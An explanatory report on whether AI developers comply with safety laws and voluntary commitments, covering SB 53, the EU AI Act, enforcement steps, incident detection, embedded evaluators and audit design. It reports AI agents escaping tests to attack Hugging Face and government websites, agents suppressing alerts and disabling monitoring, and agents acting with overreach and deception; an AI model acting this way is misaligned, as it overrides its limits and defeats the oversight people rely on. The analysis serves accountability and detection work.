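*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that SB 53 requires each major developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that, among other duties, developers of very capable models must have their models tested by outside experts, monitor them after release and report safety incidents (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Illinois will also require audits from 2028.

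On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on advanced AI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no standards for an auditor's independence and does not require anyone to publish audit results. A company could therefore break the accord without any public record of the violation.

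| Rule | Status | What developers must do | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and make no misleading statements about compliance | State attorney general | Potentially millions of dollars |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Reduce risks, use outside testers for very capable models, monitor them and report incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of yearly sales |
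| Illinois audit requirement | From 2028 | Undergo audits | Auditors | Not yet applicable |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Set up internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside audit and a board committee | An outside auditor that the company engages | None |

### Enforcement so far

Authorities have mostly asked questions.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Step |
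|---|---|---|
| 24 August | EU AI Office | First formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models |
| September or October | California attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack |
| By early October | US Federal Trade Commission | Probe of the whole industry |
| October | European Commission | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their models |
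| 6 November | EU AI Office | Further questions to both companies, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe |
| 16 November | California attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI |

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office sent the requests three weeks after its powers took effect. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

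The AI Act may not cover the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the EU could establish every fact about an incident and still record no violation.

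California's suit goes further than any other step. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but did not follow its own internal policies, and that it ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

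The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to every kind of business, so even a win may not produce a finding about SB 53. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, mostly on issues unrelated to testing advanced models. The number of lawsuits against a developer is therefore a poor measure of how often it breaks AI safety rules.

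### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. At that level, the company's framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

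OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, though it admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect measures and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

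Like the dispute over converted American launchers under New START, this one is mainly about what the text required. But Russia and the United States negotiated their text together, whereas OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and judged whether its own model met the condition. If the Midas Project is right, the breach was more than technical, because the rule existed to require the safeguards that were missing.

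The group built its case partly on documents OpenAI had published. A company that published a vaguer framework, or less about its models, would have been harder to accuse. Comparing developers by the number of complaints against them could therefore make the more open ones look worse.

### Scores for voluntary commitments

Researchers have also tried to score companies on all their promises, including those nobody has complained about. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onwards. They listed specific actions for each commitment and gave credit for those a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent.

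The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average score was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies received zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

A score of zero means that outsiders could not find evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its models, since firms have reasons to keep security measures secret, so a score based on disclosure probably understates the compliance of secretive companies. Arms control records usually have the opposite problem, because a state with no detected violations appears compliant even if nobody has checked. For the same reason, a count of proven violations would probably overstate secretive companies' compliance.

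### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The incidents in which models acted without authorization are better evidence about detection, because they show who noticed a problem and how long it took them.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | By 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role |
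| OpenAI models and Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal | June | OpenAI or a third party | Apparently after the Hugging Face attack | By October |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google DeepMind and Meta agents | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By October |

The agents left their test environment on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI's August technical report and coverage in Fortune date the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of its own role to 20 July. That delay is short compared with the years that outsiders often needed to expose secret weapons programmes, but OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

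Anthropic then looked through more than 140,000 of its own past test runs and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the cases went back to April, so the oldest had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The review was a search for incidents that Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had missed, so it cannot show how good that monitoring was. The attack on Hugging Face led people to search for misconduct that had already happened, as the collapse of Arthur Andersen did in the corporate fraud study.

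California similarly alleges in its complaint that other attacks by OpenAI's agents were discovered after July. The Australian case is one of these. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Virkkunen has also referred to incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and some of the independent organisations that evaluate models.

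OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI also said it had notified over 100 organisations about unauthorized access connected with its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), though a notice does not always mean that confidential data was exposed. Only OpenAI has the logs needed to check either total. The state says the company has refused to give full details and has answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

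Regulators have also depended on companies' own reports. Virkkunen said that companies do report incidents to the AI Office, but that it lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An AI company may therefore honestly report no incidents because its model prevented it from detecting them. Arms inspectors do not normally face this problem, since a state that hides a weapon knows about it.

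### Insiders and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can expose what regulators and monitoring systems miss. In arms control, defectors such as Vladimir Pasechnik revealed violations that satellites had not. Unlike defectors, AI researchers can speak publicly without leaving their country. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI's dangers, and David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team and criticised the company in The Atlantic. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, and California's attorney general has asked people with information about OpenAI to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

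OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to the press.

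OpenAI says an investigation found that three safety researchers it had fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It has not publicly specified what information they mishandled. The company described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had acknowledged, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said they had used Signal, a messaging app it had not approved, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

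The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and say the company gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

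Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who leak its designs, and dismissed employees have an interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers. But the dismissals could weaken detection of violations even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

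A small change in employees' willingness to report violations can greatly change how many are recorded. Suppose ten employees know about a violation and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If fear cuts each person's chance to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 per cent. Violations recorded through employee reports would fall by more than half even if the company's behaviour did not change.

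### How companies differ from states

Courts can order a company to hand over documents, change its practices and give up profits, whereas a treaty inspector usually has to leave if the host government refuses access. California's suit shows that this power is useful but limited. The state obtained the figure of 80 incidents from OpenAI, but after weeks of dispute over its subpoenas, it says it still does not know the full extent of the problem. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so.

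Victims also play a larger part in detecting AI violations than arms control violations. A secret missile harms nobody until someone uses it, but an attack on another company's computers may alert that company's security staff. Such attacks are therefore easier to discover than a skipped safety test or an incident inside the developer's own network, and the AI record may over-represent them.

Companies can also change their own rules more easily than a state can change a treaty. SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework, so a company that finds a commitment inconvenient may drop it without a violation. Analysts should count these changes along with breaches, as they should count withdrawals from arms control treaties.

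Investors can push companies toward or away from compliance, because they lose money if a lawsuit or product ban damages the company but gain from fast growth. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it connected with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California therefore benefits from the success of the companies it polices. The EU has a different reason for caution, because President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American firms. Neither pressure has stopped the authorities from acting, but both could affect what they call a violation.

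### Three readings of a short record

The lack of proven violations is hard to attribute to deterrence, because no developer has yet paid a penalty under the new laws. The possible fines may also be too small to deter violations. Suppose releasing a model early is worth $50 million to a company and the penalty for breaking SB 53 is $5 million. Under the deterrence condition, the company would be deterred only if it put the chance of punishment above 91 per cent. The EU's maximum fine is a stronger threat. If the gain were worth 1 per cent of yearly sales and the fine were 3 per cent, a chance above 25 per cent would be enough.

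California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and an order to stop certain tests or surrender profits could cost OpenAI far more. Fear of such orders, or of bad publicity, may already influence developers, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

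AI companies following rules they wrote for themselves are much like states signing shallow agreements. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". High compliance with such a law would therefore be weak evidence of how developers would behave under stricter rules. But even these rules drew a plausible complaint within weeks, so a company's own promises may constrain it when it wants to release a more capable model. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed agree that keeping advanced models open to human monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry. Some companies' restraint may therefore depend on what they expect their rivals to do.

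Weak detection is the explanation with the most direct support. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, Anthropic found old incidents only when it searched for them, and European officials learned of some cases from the press. Outside evaluators may also hold back. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes a California legislator who has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them return. Most of this evidence concerns what models did, so it doesn't prove that developers broke many rules. But regulators who learn about incidents mainly from developers are unlikely to reliably detect any violations behind them.

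The record is also too short to reveal violations that take years to discover. Four of the six hidden weapons violations described earlier took more than ten years to come out, while SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by early December 2026. The small number of developers makes the record even less informative. Excluding the chipmaker Nvidia, five companies that signed the White House accord develop advanced models. If each counts as one opportunity, a year without a proven violation would be consistent with an attempt rate of up to 45 per cent, even if detection were perfect. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the upper bound is 90 per cent.

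## How to make a compliance record for AI informative

More years without a proven violation would not by themselves show whether AI developers comply, or why. To tell whether a clean record came from deterrence, mutual restraint or weak detection, a future reader would need to know how often someone checked and how likely each check was to find a violation. It would also help to know whether parties behaved differently when they expected more checks. Monitors need to collect most of this information as they work, because nobody in 2035 will be able to measure how well a monitor worked in 2027.

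### What inspectors would check under an AI treaty

Baker studied nuclear verification partly to find out whether states could check compliance with an agreement on AI. He concentrates on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because it looks relatively easy to monitor. One of his example rules would stop the training of a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level.

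Baker expects chip owners to fear spies and saboteurs, governments to worry about the cost, and both to point out that no law or precedent exists for inspecting data centres. He thinks preparation could make each problem no larger than those states managed in nuclear arms control. For example, the location of a data centre may be sensitive, but Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. His rough calculations suggest that the inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

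He recommends preparing a way to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data, and a limited early system that governments can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An AI treaty that followed this path would have weak monitoring in its first years, so a clean record from that period would be poor evidence of compliance.

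*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks in more detail, for uses of thousands of chips over several months. At declared data centres, inspectors would confirm that a state produced its models as it claimed and that the models have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors would account for all the computing at known data centres and search for hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. The proposal has six layers of verification, each meant to work largely independently of the others.

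| Layer | What it would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Records of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the data match the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs new sensors and trusted computers to analyse the results |
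| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology, so states could use them soon. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but their evidence comes from published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. Many of the devices have not yet been built or stress-tested.

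### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Baker's main reservation is that states may refuse to pay as much to verify an AI agreement as a nuclear one, because they care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons. This could change as the risks of AI become more pressing.

If a state takes plutonium from a store, inspectors can measure the loss. Copying an AI model creates no such loss, because the original stays where it was. This is one reason to track chips and computing time, which are harder to duplicate.

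The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little, whereas better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability. Baker therefore wants any threshold in a treaty to change with the technology. If the threshold stayed fixed, dangerous work could move below it, and the violation rate would remain low because the rule no longer covered that work.

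Even perfect verification of a technical rule might not achieve the treaty's aim. Inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities, but Baker and colleagues point out that someone must separately establish whether the test measures the danger. This is less of a problem for nuclear inspectors, because there is little doubt that enough plutonium can be used to make a bomb.

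### The easiest way to cheat

Suppose a violator has three options: misreport work at a declared data centre (90 per cent chance of detection), run undeclared work at a known data centre (80 per cent), or build a secret data centre (20 per cent). If the options cost the same and the violator knows these figures, it will build the secret data centre. The regime's detection probability is then about 20 per cent, even though the average for the three options is 63 per cent. Raising the chance of detecting a secret data centre from 20 to 50 per cent would more than double the chance of catching this violator, while raising the chance of detecting misreporting from 90 to 99 per cent would make no difference.

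In practice the routes would differ in cost, and a large secret data centre would be expensive. Suppose a violator gains 100 if its cheating goes undetected and loses 100 if it is caught. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, it expects to gain 60 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). If secrecy adds more than 60 to the cost of the data centre, that route is no longer worth taking, and neither are the other two. Controls on chip sales could therefore deter cheating without improving detection, by making a secret data centre harder to equip.

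Extra layers of verification help most when they cover the easiest route. If a whistleblower programme and staff interviews each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the secret data centre, the chance of detection would rise from 20 to 61 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7). The true figure would probably be lower, because a government that chose only loyal staff would weaken both methods.

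Company oversight has a similar gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, although many risks depend on how developers use their models internally. A good detection rate for models awaiting release would not show how likely evaluators are to detect a breach in internal work.

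### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access to an AI company comparable to an employee's and usually works in its offices. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the idea in September 2026, and Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive promised a continuing arrangement.

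The early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

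The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed on 18 September, sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. Practice since then has met some of them. The evidence comes mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

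| Condition in the letter | Early practice |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have no other significant business with the company, and their pay does not depend on their findings | Anthropic pays Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide; METR takes no payment but receives access and tokens (credit for using AI models), according to Scripps News |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty, but only METR has employee-level access, according to CNA |
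| Evaluators publish methods and findings, subject to narrow, time-limited redactions | Terms differ between evaluators and have changed during 2026 |
| Companies cannot punish evaluators for unflattering findings | Companies still choose who evaluates them |
| Evaluators get the same access as senior staff doing similar work | Six METR employees have roughly this at Anthropic, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to CNA |

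Accenture does not meet the letter's condition on other business. Its findings may still be right, and companies also pay their financial auditors. But the study of former Arthur Andersen clients estimated that two-thirds of large corporate frauds normally go undetected, so an outside audit does not guarantee a high detection rate. METR is more independent, but not fully, because it needs continued access from the companies it assesses.

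### Who controls what evaluators publish

A violation found by an evaluator enters the public record only if the company allows the finding to be published. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The terms evaluators actually received varied widely.

METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

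Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review of part of its August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Under the newer terms for METR's embedded staff, Anthropic has no veto, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

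A study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows the limits of disclosure. METR received internal data from Anthropic over about eleven weeks and interviewed its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the embedded programme, so the programme may produce fuller reports.

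Giving outside reviewers access can change the record even when some material is redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not settle a similar question about GPT-5.3-Codex, because only OpenAI had the evidence and it assessed its own compliance.

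### Claims that someone can check

Even an auditor with full access needs a definite claim to audit. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control.

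Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, proposes that outsiders either assess how developers train their models or verify the developers' own safety claims. Assessors would look at intermediate versions of a model, the rewards used in training and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo considers tests of the finished model insufficient.

Verifying claims works best if the company commits to details in advance, as a state does when it declares the number of missiles at each base. An auditor can check the claim "We reviewed every serious alert within 24 hours in March" by sampling those alerts, while "We monitor our agents carefully" is hard to refute. This approach covers only what the company chooses to claim, so a regulator or a common standard would have to specify which claims every developer must make.

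METR also wants companies to log serious misbehaviour by AI agents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how training might have produced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. If it would have, the recorded incidents understate the danger. In October, METR also asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

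### Making the count meaningful

Auditors can estimate how common violations are only if they choose some cases at random. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's 10,000 internal tests break a rule. If auditors follow up 50 tips and find 20 violations, the tips were useful, but the 40 per cent rate doesn't show how common violations are in the other tests. A random sample of 500 tests should contain about five violations, close to the true rate. Auditors need both methods and should report the results separately. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own research on model behaviour, in which researchers deliberately looked for interesting failures, so the frequencies are only rough. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, at times the evaluator chooses, as one option. These would also keep a company from preparing for the audit.

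A compliance record should also state how many cases were checked, not just how many violations were found. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The list is good evidence that such behaviour happens, but it doesn't show how often. According to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), OpenAI published six reports in September of concerning behaviour it had found during training or evaluation over several months. These have the same limitation, since six incidents in 1,000 tests would be far more worrying than six in a million. Anthropic's search of its old tests is more useful in this respect, because the company said how many it had examined.

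The share of cases that monitors could see also matters. METR and Redwood estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If monitors caught 90 per cent of misbehaviour in eligible traffic, and misbehaviour was equally common in the rest, they would catch between 68 and 85 per cent overall. If most misbehaviour was in the ineligible traffic, they would catch far less.

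Each entry in the record should give the dates when the violation began, was discovered and became public. Suppose a company commits 20 violations every year, and monitors find eight of each year's violations that year and six more the next. They would record eight in the first year and 14 in the second, although the company's conduct had not changed. With the start and discovery dates, a reader could see that six of the 14 had begun the year before. Without them, the increase would look like worse conduct, and the most recent year would always look better than it was.

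Records should also separate declared from undeclared activity, so that good results in one do not hide poor detection in the other. For companies, this could mean separate figures for released models, internal use and work that evaluators discovered themselves. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), notes that evaluators have different disclosure norms because their interests differ. It proposes common reporting principles so that readers can compare results.

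### Planted violations

The most direct way to measure how well monitors detect violations is to create some and count how many they find. A regulator could arrange with a few senior staff to remove a required test result from a safety file, or to add a harmless false entry to a log, without telling the auditors. The two sides of a treaty could let a neutral body insert errors into some of their declarations.

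Suppose auditors find 15 of 20 planted cases. The estimated detection probability is 75 per cent, but with only 20 cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 per cent. If the auditors then examine 100 real cases, chosen at random, and find no violations, the upper bound on the attempt rate is, by the rule of three, 3 / (100 × 0.75), or 4 per cent. If the detection probability is only 51 per cent, the bound is about 6 per cent. Planting 100 cases and finding 75 would narrow the interval to about 65 to 83 per cent, and the bound calculated from its low end would be about 4.6 per cent.

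These bounds apply only to violations like the planted ones. Suppose the same auditors also look for 20 planted cases of undeclared work and find three. The estimated detection probability is 15 per cent, with an interval from about 3 to 38 per cent. A clean record over 100 audits would be compatible with violations in 20 per cent of cases, or in more than 90 per cent if the detection probability is at the low end of that interval.

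Planted cases may also be easier to find than real ones, because people who want to conceal something work harder at it than people running a test. Redwood Research raises a related doubt about tests for harmful aims in AI models. Researchers can check these tests by deliberately training bad behaviour into similar models, but Redwood argues that this does not yet give strong evidence that the tests would catch a real case. The detection rate for planted cases is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the rate for real ones, which makes a low rate a clear warning.

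### Telling deterrence from restraint

Planted violations can show how often auditors detect violations, but not why parties comply. To investigate that, a regulator could vary the chance of an audit that it announces. Suppose it tells the managers of 400 randomly chosen projects that they face a 10 per cent chance of an audit, and the managers of another 400 that they face a 50 per cent chance. At the end of the year, auditors examine all 800 projects equally closely. If they find 24 violations in the first group and eight in the second, the higher chance of an audit probably deterred some managers. If they find four in each group, and planted cases show that the auditors would have noticed most violations, restraint is the better explanation.

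The result would be less clear if one executive made the decisions for many projects, or if a company moved its riskiest work to the projects with fewer audits. The company might then commit as many violations as before, just as some governments avoided nuclear inspectors by working at secret sites. With only a handful of developers or states, regulators could not simply compare them, but they could vary inspections between sites and years. They could also record what each party planned before a rule took effect, which would help show how much the rule required it to change.

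### Costs and objections

Evaluators are scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite raising money. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would need far more people than the one researcher that METR and Redwood each sent to test OpenAI's monitoring. Assessments also take time from company staff who might otherwise work on safety. A small random sample with good records may therefore be more useful than many shallow reviews.

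Companies reasonably fear that evaluators will learn secrets and take them to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. Governments would face the same problem with AI treaties. Baker and colleagues add that careless verification could hold back innovation or concentrate power in whoever runs it. They propose limiting checks to very large uses of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

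Publishing detection rates could help violators choose the method least likely to be detected. But if a regulator kept every rate secret, outsiders could not judge a clean record. The regulator could instead publish the overall rates after a delay and give details of current weaknesses only to those who can fix them.

Better records may also penalise honest companies. A developer that looks hard for violations will report more of them than one that hardly looks, and bad publicity could lead it to look less. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although it wants clearer standards for what future assessments disclose. Publishing each company's detection rate beside its number of violations would make comparison fairer. Ten violations found with a 90 per cent chance of detection imply about 11 in total, while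 four found with a 10 per cent chance imply about 40. Regulators could also punish hidden violations more severely than self-reported ones, so that a developer has less to lose by finding its own mistakes.
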